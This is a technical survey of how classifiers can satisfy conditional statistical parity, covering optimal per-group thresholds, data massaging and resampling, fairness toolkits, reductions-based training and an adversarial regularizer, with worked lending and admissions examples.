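Suppose an aid agency can split its budget between a road and a well. Spending everything on the road would bring a benefit of 1 to village A and 0.5 to village B, while spending everything on the well would bring 1 to B and nothing to A. The road alone gives the highest total, 1.5. Under max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, the agency spends two-thirds on the road and one-third on the well. Each village then gets 2/3, for a total of 4/3. This is 11% below the highest total, so the price of fairness is 11%.

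The price of fairness is the share of the maximum total benefit that is lost by imposing a fairness constraint. Bertsimas and co-authors prove upper limits on it for problems where the possible divisions form a convex set and each party's best possible outcome is worth the same. For n parties, the limit under max-min fairness is 1 − 4n/(n + 1)², which is 11% for two parties and 67% for ten. Under proportional fairness, a less strict criterion, the limit is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n, or about 9% and 47%.

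The accuracy cost also compares a constrained optimum with an unconstrained one, but it measures a loss to the decision-maker. In the allocation problem the benefits go to the villages, whereas in lending a wrongly approved applicant counts as one error whether the loan helps or ruins them. Parity also does not guarantee that anyone gains. A lender that puts a high cost on defaults may satisfy it by refusing people in the group with more approvals, which helps nobody in the other group. Under max-min fairness, making the better-off party worse off is an improvement only if the worst-off party gains. The limits for allocation depend only on the number of parties, but no similar formula exists for the accuracy cost, which depends on the distribution of scores.

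### Which criteria the theory covers

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved the threshold form for conditional statistical parity, but only for exact parity, and they gave no formula for the thresholds. Later work on optimal fair classifiers mostly states its results for other criteria, so readers have to check whether those results also apply to conditional statistical parity.

Zeng and colleagues call a measure of disparity linear if it is a weighted sum of decisions. For the gap in approval rates, each approval in A has weight 1/w_A and each approval in B has weight −1/w_B. Accuracy is also a weighted sum, since approving a person with score p adds 2p − 1. The task is therefore to maximize one weighted sum while limiting another. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the most powerful statistical tests, solves this problem. The best rule approves a person if 2p − 1 exceeds t times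 the person's weight, where t is a single number that depends on the slack.

A measure is bilinear if the weight is also a linear function of the person's score. Equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, is bilinear. A person with a higher score is more likely to repay and so counts for more. The best rule still has one threshold per group, but the thresholds no longer shift by a fixed amount. If 40% of all applicants are repayers in A and 20% are repayers in B, t = 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.57 and 0.40.

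Zeng and colleagues don't discuss conditional parity, but their thresholds and convexity result hold within each stratum because the gap in a single stratum is linear in approvals. The weight is 1/P(A and ℓ) for approvals in A within the stratum, −1/P(B and ℓ) for approvals in B within the stratum, and zero for everyone outside it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extend the theory to more than two outcomes, such as when a bank sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk. Their rule starts with the probability of each class. It subtracts from that probability if the applicant resembles a group that would otherwise be placed in the class too often, adds to it if the group would otherwise be placed there too rarely, and picks the class with the highest total. The proof allows tied scores.

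Because the rule jumps from one class to another, it is hard to estimate from data. Zhang and colleagues smooth it by adding a reward of strength τ for randomness. With m classes, smoothing raises the error rate by at most τ × log m, which is 1.1 percentage points for three classes and τ = 0.01.

Their list of criteria does not include conditional parity either. Conditional parity would fit if each combination of group and stratum counted as its own group, and the constraint compared only combinations from the same stratum. But the number of multipliers grows quickly. Three classes, two groups and four strata would require 24, all estimated from the same data.

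*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* estimates the trade-off curve without training a fair classifier. The method needs only each person's group and "soft label", meaning the probability of the outcome. It estimates the group shares from one part of the data and uses them to set the thresholds for any λ. It then estimates the error rate and the gap under those thresholds from the other part. The gap shrinks steadily as λ rises, so a search can adjust λ until the gap reaches the target. For statistical parity, λ never has to exceed the larger group's share, so the search has a known range.

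Mohit Sharma and his co-authors tested the method on synthetic data, on images that many people had labelled, and on the Adult income records. The estimated curve lay below those of three existing methods for training or adjusting fair classifiers, so none of them was more accurate than the estimated limit. A fourth method produced a lower curve for statistical parity, but it optimizes a looser bound, and there may be no classifier that reaches it.

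The guarantees require a lot of data. In the worst case, estimating the error rate to within two points with 95% confidence takes about 215,000 people in the second part alone. The soft labels for the Adult data came from a logistic regression, so the Adult curve shows the best trade-off only if the regression's probabilities are right. The method covers statistical parity and equal opportunity. An auditor could run it separately within each stratum, but few datasets have strata large enough for the guarantees to apply.

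| Result | Criteria named | Conditional parity |
|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Statistical parity, conditional statistical parity, predictive equality | Covered, for exact parity |
| Zhao and Gordon | Statistical parity | Bound applies within each stratum |
| Menon and Williamson | Statistical parity, equal opportunity | Not named; rule applies within each stratum |
| Zeng and colleagues | Statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality, equalized odds | Not named; linear within each stratum |
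| Chen and colleagues | Statistical parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, several attributes at once | Not named; fits as a set of comparisons |
| Zhang and colleagues | Statistical parity, equal opportunity, two forms of equalized odds, equal accuracy | Not named; fits with group and stratum combined |
| *Practical Estimation* | Statistical parity, equal opportunity | Not named; needs a separate run per stratum |

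### The extra cost of ignoring the group

A lender that is not allowed to use group membership has to rely on what it can infer about the group from applicants' records, and achieving parity can then reduce accuracy much more.

In stratum H, 60 people in A and 40 in B score 0.9, and everyone else scores 0.3. Without a constraint, the lender approves only those who score 0.9, and its error rate in the stratum is 20%. Suppose applicants live in a northern or a southern district. Among both high and low scorers, 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B live in the south. The district does not affect repayment.

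| What the lender sees | Additional approvals | Error rate in the stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Score and group | 20 in B | 24% |
| Score and district | 24 in B, 4 in A | 25.6% |
| Score only | All 100 remaining applicants | 40% |

A lender that sees each applicant's group can reach parity by approving 20 low scorers from B. A lender that sees only each applicant's district has to approve 28 people, half of the low scorers in the south. That is 40% more approvals, because four of the 28 are from A and approving them widens the gap that the other approvals close.

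The lender that sees only the score must give up on prediction to reach parity. Group A has more high scorers, so any rule that favours them favours A, and the lender has to approve the same share of high and low scorers. The best it can do is approve everyone. Alignment is complete in this case because the score is the only clue to the group. Adding the district reduces the loss of accuracy because it gives information about the group but not about repayment.

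Chen and colleagues use this reasoning to give each applicant a "bias score", which is the amount by which reversing the decision would narrow the gap, divided by the lender's confidence |2p − 1|. The best rule reverses the decisions with the highest bias scores. In the example, the score is 3.6 for low scorers in the south and 1.8 for high scorers in the north, so the lender starts with low scorers in the south. The score is negative for the other two combinations because reversing those decisions would widen the gap. For conditional statistical parity, the lender would calculate the scores separately in each stratum.

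Some of the accuracy that a group-blind lender loses comes from not seeing the group, rather than from a fairness constraint. Suppose that two equally large groups have identical records, but members of A repay with probability 0.8 and members of B with probability 0.4. A lender that sees the group approves A and refuses B, with an error rate of 30%. One that doesn't see it estimates 0.6 for everyone and approves them all, which satisfies parity and has an error rate of 40%. The accuracy cost of parity is therefore ten percentage points relative to the lender that sees the group, and zero relative to the best group-blind classifier. A reported accuracy cost is hard to interpret without its baseline.

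Within a stratum, a group-blind lender can't use the legitimate factors to infer an applicant's group, because everyone there has the same values for them. If income band and employment status are both legitimate, the lender can use only the remaining features to adjust its decisions. Adding legitimate factors leaves fewer of these features, but it may also shrink the gaps between groups that need closing.

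## Enforcing parity by changing training data or thresholds

An organisation can enforce conditional statistical parity without changing its learning algorithm. It can alter the past decisions the algorithm learns from, or keep the trained model and alter the thresholds that turn scores into decisions.

Deleting the protected attribute from the training data may not remove bias from a classifier's predictions. Žliobaitė and colleagues tested this on simulated admissions data for 10,000 men and 10,000 women with test scores spread evenly from 1 to 100. In one scenario, the university adds five points to each man's score, subtracts five from each woman's, and admits everyone who ends up above 70. This admits 35% of the men and 25% of the women. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men apply to medicine and the rest apply to computer science, medicine admits 27% of its applicants and computer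 science 33%, although both apply the same standard. Žliobaitė and colleagues trained a decision tree, which classifies people through a series of simple questions, on test scores and programmes alone. Its predictions still favoured men because programme choice was correlated with sex. The bias disappeared only when men and women chose programmes in the same proportions.

Deleting programme as well would work in this scenario, but the classifier would lose information it needs if one programme really were more selective. Training a separate model for each programme leaves less data for each model, and someone still has to correct the biased labels first.

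### Massaging and resampling

Local massaging changes some of the recorded decisions and leaves the rest of each record alone. It has six steps:

1. Split the records into strata by the legitimate factor.
2. In each stratum, train a ranker, which is a model that estimates each applicant's probability of admission from the recorded decisions.
3. Set a target rate for the stratum, the plain average of the men's and women's admission rates.
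4. For each sex, multiply the number of applicants by the distance between their rate and the target. This is the number of labels to change.
5. In the favoured group, change "admitted" to "refused" for the admitted people with the lowest estimated probabilities. In the other group, change "refused" to "admitted" for the refused people with the highest.
6. Train an ordinary classifier on the changed records.

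The fifth step picks people near the boundary because a modest bonus or penalty changes the outcome only for them. The ranker learns from biased decisions, but it only has to order people of the same sex and programme correctly, and a fixed bonus for one sex does not change that order.

In the admissions example where both programmes favour men, massaging makes these changes:

| Programme and sex | Applicants | Recorded rate | Target rate | Labels changed |
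|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, women | 800 | 15% | 20% | 40 to admitted |
| Medicine, men | 200 | 25% | 20% | 10 to refused |
| Computer science, women | 200 | 35% | 40% | 10 to admitted |
| Computer science, men | 800 | 45% | 40% | 40 to refused |
| All | 2,000 | 30% | 30% | 100 |

Equalising the overall admission rates at 30%, with no regard to programme, would take 220 changes.

Local preferential sampling leaves every label as it is and changes how often some records appear in the training data. In medicine, it deletes the ten admitted men closest to the boundary and duplicates the ten refused men closest to it, so that 40 of 200 men's records show an admission. It also deletes 40 refused women and duplicates 40 admitted ones, so that 160 of 800 women's records show an admission, the same 20% rate as for men. The pseudocode in the 2011 paper deletes and duplicates only half as many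 records. That works out to admission rates of 22.5% for men and 17.5% for women, so anyone who implements the method needs the full numbers.

### Choosing the common rate

Any common rate within a stratum satisfies the criterion, but a badly chosen one can preserve the old bias. In the simulated university, which applied one standard to both programmes, a fair process would have admitted 30% in each. Equalising the sexes at each programme's existing overall rate, 27% in medicine and 33% in computer science, satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly. But the old bias remains in medicine's lower rate, and because most women apply there, the university still admits 28.2% of women and 31.8% of men. The unweighted average of the two sexes' rates is 30% in both programmes, so using it as the common rate removes the bias.

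The table compares four choices for the admissions example. All four satisfy conditional statistical parity.

| Common rate | Medicine | Computer science | Labels changed | Women admitted overall | Men admitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of the larger group | 15% | 45% | 40 | 21% | 39% |
| Existing rate of the programme | 17% | 43% | 64 | 22.2% | 37.8% |
| Plain average | 20% | 40% | 100 | 24% | 36% |
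| Men's rate | 25% | 45% | 100 | 29% | 41% |

The choice of rates that changes the fewest labels leaves the widest overall gap. It sets medicine at the women's old rate and computer science at the men's, because women are the majority in medicine and men are the majority in computer science. Choosing rates for accuracy on past decisions tends to favour this option, even though those decisions may be biased. The best threshold rule has the same tendency, because it moves the larger group's threshold least.

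The plain average is right only if the bias helped men as much as it hurt women. If the committee marked women down but gave men no bonus, the unbiased rate would be the men's rate. The records look the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the rate needs other evidence about how the bias worked.

### Tests on census data

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. One was a sample of 15,696 people from the Adult income records. The other was a set of 60,420 people from the 2001 Dutch census, for whom they predicted whether each had a high-income or low-income occupation. They treated each of the other attributes in turn as the legitimate factor, trained decision trees, and measured the unexplained part of the gap between men and women.

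Removing the sex attribute left much of the unexplained gap in the Adult data. Older methods that equalise overall rates overcorrected. They produced an unexplained gap in favour of women when marital status was the explanatory factor, and smaller ones for age and working hours. They also overcorrected in the Dutch data when education was the explanatory factor.

Both local methods brought the unexplained gap in the Adult data close to zero, but massaging failed when the factor was relationship status. Both methods worked less well on the Dutch data. Žliobaitė and colleagues explain that they designed the methods for cases where another attribute is strongly correlated with sex, and the Dutch data has no such attribute.

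Accuracy fell by at most 5%. This early result comes from one type of classifier, scored against the original records, which contain the discrimination that the methods remove.

### When equal labels give unequal decisions

A classifier trained on records with equal admission rates may still admit men and women at different rates. Suppose massaging has set both sexes' rates in a stratum to 20%, and the classifier admits everyone whose predicted probability of admission is at least one half. If the women's records clearly distinguish those who got in from those who didn't, the classifier admits 20% of the women. If the men's records are of little use for predicting admission, every man has a predicted probability of about 0.2, and the classifier admits no men.

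Zeng and colleagues avoid this by working out what training data would lead an ordinary classifier to learn the most accurate fair rule. If a group's threshold should be H, they resample its records to give weight 1 − H to people with the outcome and weight H to people without it. For example, if group A needs a threshold of 0.6, repayers get weight 0.4 and defaulters get weight 0.6. Among applicants with a 0.6 chance of repaying, the weighted totals are then equal (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6). An ordinary classifier draws its line where both outcomes are equally likely, so it will draw it at those applicants.

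The right thresholds are unknown at the start, so the method resamples, trains, measures the gap in the classifier's decisions, adjusts, and repeats. For neural networks, Zeng and colleagues save time by adjusting the sampling during training instead of retraining from scratch each time. They tested the method on statistical parity, but a lender could apply it to conditional statistical parity by giving each stratum its own weights.

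### Setting thresholds in each stratum

Adjusting thresholds is more direct, because it acts on the decisions themselves. The procedure follows from the theorem that the most accurate rule has one threshold for each group in each stratum:

1. Train any model that gives each person a risk score.
2. Score a separate set of people whose outcomes are known, and divide them by stratum and group.
3. Choose a common approval rate for each stratum.
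4. Set each group's threshold so that this share of its members scores at or above it.
5. Compare each new applicant's score with the threshold for their group and stratum.

If a stratum contains 500 men and 300 women and the common rate is 40%, the men's threshold is the 200th highest score among the men, and the women's is the 120th highest among the women. To find the most accurate rate, the lender can count the errors that each rate from 0% to 100% would have produced and choose the one with the fewest, separately in each stratum.

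Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that Feldman and co-workers devised for statistical parity. It replaces each score with the person's percentile within their own group, so a black defendant who is riskier than 90% of black defendants gets the same new score as a white defendant who is riskier than 90% of white defendants. A single threshold on the percentiles then gives equal rates. For conditional statistical parity, the percentiles would be calculated within each combination of group and stratum. The result is the best rule only if the procedure converts risk scores rather than individual features such as income.

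The thresholds would equalise approval rates even if the scores were random numbers, but accuracy depends on the quality of the scores. If the lender uses the scores themselves to choose the common rate, they must also be calibrated, because the lender judges each rate by the chances of the last man and the last woman approved. Suppose both have a score of 0.5 but the model overstates women's chances by 0.1. The lender then believes it breaks even by approving such a pair when it is losing. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calibrated their scores with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. A lender that instead counts actual errors at each rate needs only scores that rank applicants correctly within each group.

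The second step calls for separate data because flexible models can fit their training data perfectly. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, trained a decision tree on the Adult data with a method that enforces equal approval rates among people who have the outcome. The tree made no errors on the training data, so the gap there was zero and the method had nothing to correct. The gap on new data was 8.8 points. It was 1.1 points when they chose thresholds on data the model had not seen.

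### Small strata, ties and missing groups

Small strata make parity harder to enforce as well as to audit, because each threshold is an estimate. Thresholds set from 50 men and 50 women will typically leave a gap in selection rates of about 10 percentage points among later applicants. With 5,000 of each, the gap would be about one point.

In their study of defendants in Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues grouped defendants by prior convictions into four bins: none, one or two, three or four, and five or more. They used 70% of the 3,377 defendants, about 2,360, to train the score and find a threshold for each combination of race and bin. With two races and four bins, that averages about 300 people per threshold. They repeated the exercise on 100 random splits of the data and averaged the results.

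Corbett-Davies and colleagues broke ties between scores at random. Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, switches at random between two nearby thresholds. In an example from its documentation, a model predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital and must flag equal shares of the men and women who do return. The model flags every woman who scores above 0.110, and women between 0.096 and 0.110 with probability 0.37. The documentation warns that random decisions are unacceptable in some settings. The lender can avoid them by accepting a small gap between the groups.

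The procedure also needs each person's group at the time of the decision, which anti-discrimination law may forbid a lender to use. Delaney and colleagues propose a method for people whose group is unknown. A second model predicts each person's group, and the method sets a threshold for each predicted group so that rates match across the true groups. They found little difference between assigning each person to a single predicted group and varying the threshold with the model's confidence.

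When an organisation has a model's yes-or-no predictions but not its scores, it can flip some of the predictions within each stratum. *FairMod* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) counts people by prediction, protected attributes and true outcome, then calculates how many predictions to flip in each category to bring every gap within a tolerance, favouring flips that correct past errors. It handles several protected attributes at once, which matters because closing the gap between men and women can widen the gap between races. On four real datasets the method did about as well as existing ones. But it flips predictions with the same probability for everyone who shares a stratum, a prediction and protected attributes, so a borderline applicant is as likely to lose an approval as a strong one. A threshold on scores would prevent this.

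### Why massaging a good rule does not give the best one

Massaging can also change a finished rule's decisions instead of past records, but it generally doesn't produce the best thresholds, even if the lender starts with the best unconstrained rule. The version that Corbett-Davies and colleagues criticise keeps each stratum's overall approval rate, whereas the 2011 version changes it to the unweighted average of the two groups' rates. Both versions give the same overall rate when the groups are the same size.

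Massaging chooses the right people within each group because it works outwards from the boundary, which produces a threshold for each group. The problem is the common approval rate it gives the groups. Suppose a stratum has two equally large groups and c is 0.5. Scores are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9 in group A and from 0 to 1 in group B. A single threshold of 0.5 approves 80% of A and 50% of B.

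| Rule | Approved in each group | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | 65% | 0.575 | 0.35 | 1.69 points |
| Most accurate rule | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 points |

Under massaging, the last person approved in A has a 0.575 chance of repaying and the last in B has a 0.35 chance. Their average is 0.46, so approving such a pair adds more errors than it prevents, and the lender should approve fewer people in both groups. Massaging doesn't make this adjustment because it fixes the approval rate in advance. The loss in accuracy here is only about a fifth of a percentage point, but it grows when one group has many more people near the threshold than the other.

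Even when the total number of approvals is fixed, massaging can distribute them poorly across strata. It keeps each income band's total unchanged, but the lender might do better to approve more people in one band and fewer in another.

### The plug-in rule

Zeng and colleagues' fair plug-in rule applies the formula for the best thresholds with estimates in place of the true probabilities. A lender first estimates each person's risk score with any model. It then raises group A's threshold above 0.5 and lowers group B's below 0.5, each by t divided by twice the group's share. The only unknown is t, which has the same role as the multiplier λ on the trade-off curve. The lender can find t by bisection, which repeatedly tests the middle of the possible range and discards the half that cannot contain the answer.

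In the earlier example, two equally large groups have scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B. The thresholds are 0.5 + t for A and 0.5 − t for B.

| t | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 points | Raise t |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | −100 points | Lower t |
| 0.25 | 31.3% | 68.8% | −37.5 points | Lower t |
| 0.125 | 46.9% | 53.1% | −6.3 points | Lower t |
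| 0.0625 | 54.7% | 45.3% | 9.4 points | Raise t |
| 0.094 | 50.8% | 49.2% | 1.6 points | Raise t |

The search is converging to the exact answer, 0.1. A lender that permits a gap of two points could stop at the last row. The rule chooses the common rate and the thresholds together, which saves a step compared with the quantile procedure, but it needs calibrated scores because the formula places the thresholds around 0.5.

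Zeng and colleagues tested the rule on simulated data for which they could calculate the best possible classifier, using 10,000 people for training and 5,000 for testing. When they allowed a gap of 10 points in approval rates, the gap averaged 10.0 points and accuracy was 73.6%, the same as the theoretical best. When they required exact parity, accuracy was 72.2%, compared with a theoretical best of 72.7%, and the gap averaged 1.3 points, about what chance produces in a test set of that size. On the Adult data, allowed gaps of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 points led to average gaps of 0.6, 4.0, 8.2, 12.2 and 15.8 points.

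These tests cover statistical parity. Under conditional statistical parity, each stratum would have its own t, found by a separate search, with the groups' shares measured within the stratum. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the plug-in approach to several protected attributes at once. It adjusts each person's threshold using the estimated probability that they belong to each group, so it also works when a lender cannot see group membership.

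### Software

Current toolkits make it easy to adjust thresholds for statistical parity, but offer less help with the conditional version. Fairlearn's guide, *Common fairness metrics*, explains why an auditor might compare approval rates within departments, but Fairlearn's tool for setting thresholds does not support parity within departments. As of late November 2026, the documentation lists statistical parity, equalized odds and equality of any single error rate as possible constraints, and the tool returns an error if the user supplies legitimate factors. Since version 0.13.0, users can set a tolerance instead of requiring exact parity, except for equalized odds.

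The similar package error-parity lists statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds on its *Constraints* page, all with a tolerance, but not conditional parity. Like Fairlearn, it reaches exact targets by randomly mixing at most two thresholds, as *Core concepts* explains.

Users of either package can still enforce conditional statistical parity by running the tool once for each stratum. If the aim is the fewest errors, combining the separate results gives the best overall rule, because no stratum's thresholds affect another's. Running the tool once with every combination of sex and income band as a protected group would be a mistake, because it would also force equal approval rates across income bands, which is statistical parity with extra groups.

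OxonFair, from the University of Oxford, goes furthest in supporting conditional measures. Its functions for measuring fairness optionally accept a legitimate factor, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard information sheets on methods for reducing bias, lists conditional measures among those OxonFair can enforce. More generally, OxonFair can enforce any measure that is a weighted sum of each group's correct and incorrect decisions. It sets one threshold per group, searching for the combination that best serves the user's objective within the permitted gap. With two groups, the two thresholds cannot in general equalise rates in four income bands at once, so exact parity in every band still requires separate thresholds for each band.

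The number of threshold combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. In tests by Delaney and colleagues on the Adult data, the search took 0.04 seconds for two groups and 43 seconds for five. Two sexes in four income bands would need eight thresholds, so solving four problems with two thresholds each is much faster than solving one problem with eight.

| Toolkit | What its thresholds can equalise | Conditional statistical parity |
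|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Approval rates, single error rates, or both error rates | Rejects legitimate factors; run once per stratum |
| error-parity | Approval rates, single error rates, or both error rates | Not listed; run once per stratum |
| OxonFair | Any weighted sum of correct and incorrect decisions | Listed as supported; exact parity needs thresholds per stratum |

No toolkit chooses the legitimate factors or checks that the strata are large enough. The OxonFair usage example enforces statistical parity to within 2% and reuses the training data to set the thresholds, with a note about the risk of overfitting. A user who copies it with a flexible model could see no gap in selection rates on the training data but a large one among new applicants.

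## Enforcing parity while the model is trained

A lender can set separate thresholds for each group and stratum only if it knows each applicant's group and is allowed to use that information. If the law forbids using it, or if the rule has to be short enough for a loan officer to follow by hand, the lender can instead enforce conditional statistical parity while training the model.

Training adjusts a model to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The most common way to bring in parity is to add a penalty:

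loss + λ × disparity

As on the trade-off curve, a larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. Developers cannot tell in advance what gap a given λ will leave, so they usually train a series of models and choose one. Alternatively, they can impose a hard constraint by minimising the loss among models whose gap is at most δ. This sets the maximum gap directly, although the limit holds only for the training data.

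### Separate models and restricted models

With few strata, a lender can train a separate model in each stratum and apply any technique for statistical parity there. But each model then learns only from its own stratum. If age affects income in much the same way in every occupation, a single model can learn this from everybody, while separate models must each learn it from a fraction of the data. Xu and colleagues warn that separate models may overfit when the legitimate factor takes many values, and separate models can't be used at all when the factor is continuous. The Adult income records list 14 occupations, two of them so rare that Ghassemi and colleagues merged them with a third.

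The lender can also train one model on only the legitimate factors. This satisfies the criterion automatically, but the model cannot separate applicants who would repay from those who would not within a stratum. In the worked example with 400 applicants in income bands H and L, 60% of applicants in H would repay and 42% in L. The most accurate rule based on income alone approves everyone in H and refuses everyone in L, with an error rate of 41%, compared with 25% for the most accurate rule under conditional statistical parity.

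Ghassemi and colleagues found similar losses on real data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A neural network that predicted cannabis use from a survey had an AUC of 0.85 with all the features and 0.60 with education alone. On the Adult records, occupation alone gave 0.55.

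### Repeated training with new weights

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn fair classification into a series of ordinary training runs. Their method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples, and it needs a permitted gap and training records that include each person's group. It handles every criterion that limits a linear combination of averages, where each average covers a subset of people that does not depend on the classifier's decisions. They work through statistical parity and equalized odds but do not name conditional statistical parity, which also fits because the approval rate of one group in one stratum is such an average. Calibration does not fit, because it compares people with the same score, and the model produces that score.

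The method runs as follows:

1. For each group in each stratum, write down two inequalities, which together keep the group's approval rate within the permitted distance of the stratum's overall rate.
2. Give each inequality a multiplier, which is the price of violating it.
3. Convert the multipliers into a cost for approving each person and a cost for refusing them, and train a classifier that minimises the total cost.
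4. Measure the classifier's approval rates. Raise the multipliers of the violated inequalities relative to the others.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the average of all the classifiers so far is close enough to optimal.

Refusing someone costs 1 if they would have repaid and 0 otherwise. For equalized odds, Agarwal and colleagues derive a cost of approval that depends on the person's group and true outcome. Replacing the outcome with the legitimate factors gives the version for conditional statistical parity:

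cost of approving = (1 if the person would default) + λ(a, ℓ) / P(a, ℓ) − Σ λ(a′, ℓ) / P(ℓ)

Here λ(a, ℓ) combines the two multipliers for group a in stratum ℓ. It is positive when the method pushes that group's approval rate down and negative when it pushes the rate up. P(a, ℓ) is the share of all people who belong to that group and stratum, P(ℓ) is the share who belong to the stratum, and the sum runs over the groups.

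In band H of the worked example, 60 of the 100 people in A and 40 of the 100 in B score 0.9, and the rest score 0.3. Each group in H makes up a quarter of all applicants. Suppose the multipliers have reached 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. Approving someone in A then costs an extra 0.4, and approving someone in B costs 0.4 less. For the learning algorithm, this amounts to giving the records different weights:

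| | Weight of each repayer | Weight of each defaulter | Threshold the classifier should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band H, group A | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Band H, group B | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Band L, both groups | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

At these weights, the classifier does equally well whether it approves or rejects the 60 people in B who score 0.3. In some training runs it will approve all of them, and in others none. If it approves them in a third of the runs, the approval rate in B averages 60% across runs, the same as in A.

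The output is therefore a probability distribution over the trained classifiers. For each new applicant, the lender draws one classifier from this distribution and uses its decision. In the example, this gives the same rates as the best rule.

If the features include the group, the method approximates thresholds for each group and stratum. If they don't, the lender still needs people's groups during training but not when it makes decisions, and the classifier has to close the gap using the other information in the records. The version in the Fairlearn toolkit treats the learning algorithm as a black box. According to *BiMi Sheets*, the algorithm needs only a function for fitting a model and one for making predictions, and no information about the constraint.

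Agarwal and colleagues prove that the classifier's error is close to the lowest possible and that its gaps are close to the permitted ones. For most types of model, the uncertainty about each gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people used to measure it, which for conditional statistical parity means the people in one group and one stratum. Suppose 10,000 people divide evenly into two groups. Splitting each group into 50 equal strata cuts each cell from 5,000 people to 100, which makes the guarantee about seven times looser. Computing time is less of a problem because the worst-case number of training runs grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so going from one stratum to 14 multiplies it by about 2.5.

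A lender that does not want randomized decisions can train one classifier for each point in a grid of multiplier values and pick the best. With two groups, statistical parity requires a search over one multiplier, but conditional statistical parity requires one multiplier per stratum, so trying ten values for each of 14 occupations would take 10¹⁴ training runs.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the Adult records, the Dutch census, data on defendants scored by COMPAS (a commercial tool for predicting reoffending) and a study of law students. They compared it with adjusting a finished model's decisions and, for statistical parity, with reweighting and relabelling the training data. Their method matched or beat these baselines. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little effect on accuracy, and the error rate rose most, in relative terms, on the Dutch census. The experiments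 covered only statistical parity and equalized odds. Equalized odds divides people into two strata, by outcome, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works with many small strata.

### An adversary that guesses the group

Xu and colleagues designed a penalty, the Derivable Conditional Fairness Regularizer (DCFR), for legitimate factors that are continuous or take many values. It uses three neural networks. The first turns a person's record, including their group, into a list of numbers called a representation. The second predicts the outcome from the representation. The third, the adversary, uses the representation and the legitimate factors to estimate how likely the person is to belong to group A. If the adversary can do no better than it could with the legitimate factors alone, the representation carries no further information about the group, and any decision based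 on the representation satisfies conditional statistical parity.

The first two networks minimise, and the adversary maximises,

prediction loss + λ × Q(h)

with

Q(h) = E[1_A × P(B | ℓ) × h] − E[1_B × P(A | ℓ) × h]

The adversary's output h lies between 0 and 1. The indicator 1_A equals 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else, and 1_B is defined the same way for group B. P(B | ℓ) is group B's share of the person's stratum.

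The weights prevent the adversary from scoring well just by guessing the larger group in a stratum. Suppose a stratum has 80 men and 20 women. Without weights, an adversary that always guessed "man" would be right 80% of the time, whatever the representation contained. The formula gives each man a weight of 0.2 and each woman a weight of 0.8, so each group has a total weight of 16, and a constant guess makes Q zero. Now suppose the representation shows only whether the lender approves the person, and it approves 40 of the men and 5 of the women. An adversary that guesses "man" for everyone approved gets a Q of (40 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.04, and the first network has to change the representation to reduce it.

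Training has two stages. In the first, each small batch of records updates the first two networks once and then the adversary five or ten times. In the second, the representation stays fixed while the prediction network continues to train until accuracy on separate data stops improving. Xu and colleagues replace h with its square in the second term of Q, and make the matching change in the first term, because the original version trained poorly. They prove that the replacement is never smaller than the original, so reducing it also limits the original. If the factor is continuous, a regression can estimate the weights P(A | ℓ) and P(B | ℓ), so the lender does not have to divide the factor into bands.

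A practical weakness of the method is that its first network takes the person's group as an input, so the lender needs to know every applicant's group. Ghassemi and colleagues note that the group can be left out, but that this generally makes predictions worse.

### Why a small penalty can hide a large gap

Ghassemi and colleagues also object that a small value of the regularizer does not guarantee a small gap. They prove that, with the best possible adversary, the regularizer equals

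E[(P(A | Z, ℓ) − P(A | ℓ))₊]

where Z is the representation and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The expression measures how much the representation changes the odds on a person's group. Parity concerns the reverse question, which is how much a person's group changes the decision. The two answers can differ widely when one group is much larger than the other.

For yes-or-no decisions, the definition of Q gives the exact relationship. If the representation shows only the decision, the regularizer equals

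Σ P(ℓ) × w_A(ℓ) × w_B(ℓ) × |gap in ℓ|

where w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of the stratum. A 25-point gap in a stratum with equal numbers of men and women adds 0.0625 before weighting by the stratum's size. The same gap in a stratum that is 99% men adds 0.0025, which is 25 times less. The model can therefore keep a large gap at little cost wherever one group is rare. Ghassemi and colleagues show the effect in simulated loan applications, in which the same value of the regularizer allowed a larger gap as the mix of men and women became more uneven.

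The method is still useful despite this objection. A representation that reveals more than the decision can only raise the regularizer, so with a good adversary its value is still an upper bound on the weighted gaps. The bound is loose in lopsided strata, so developers should measure the gaps directly instead of relying on the penalty. Xu and colleagues prove that replacing h with 1 − h only reverses the sign of Q, so the highest value is the same whichever group gets the label 1. Ghassemi and colleagues are therefore mistaken in claiming that the value depends on this choice.

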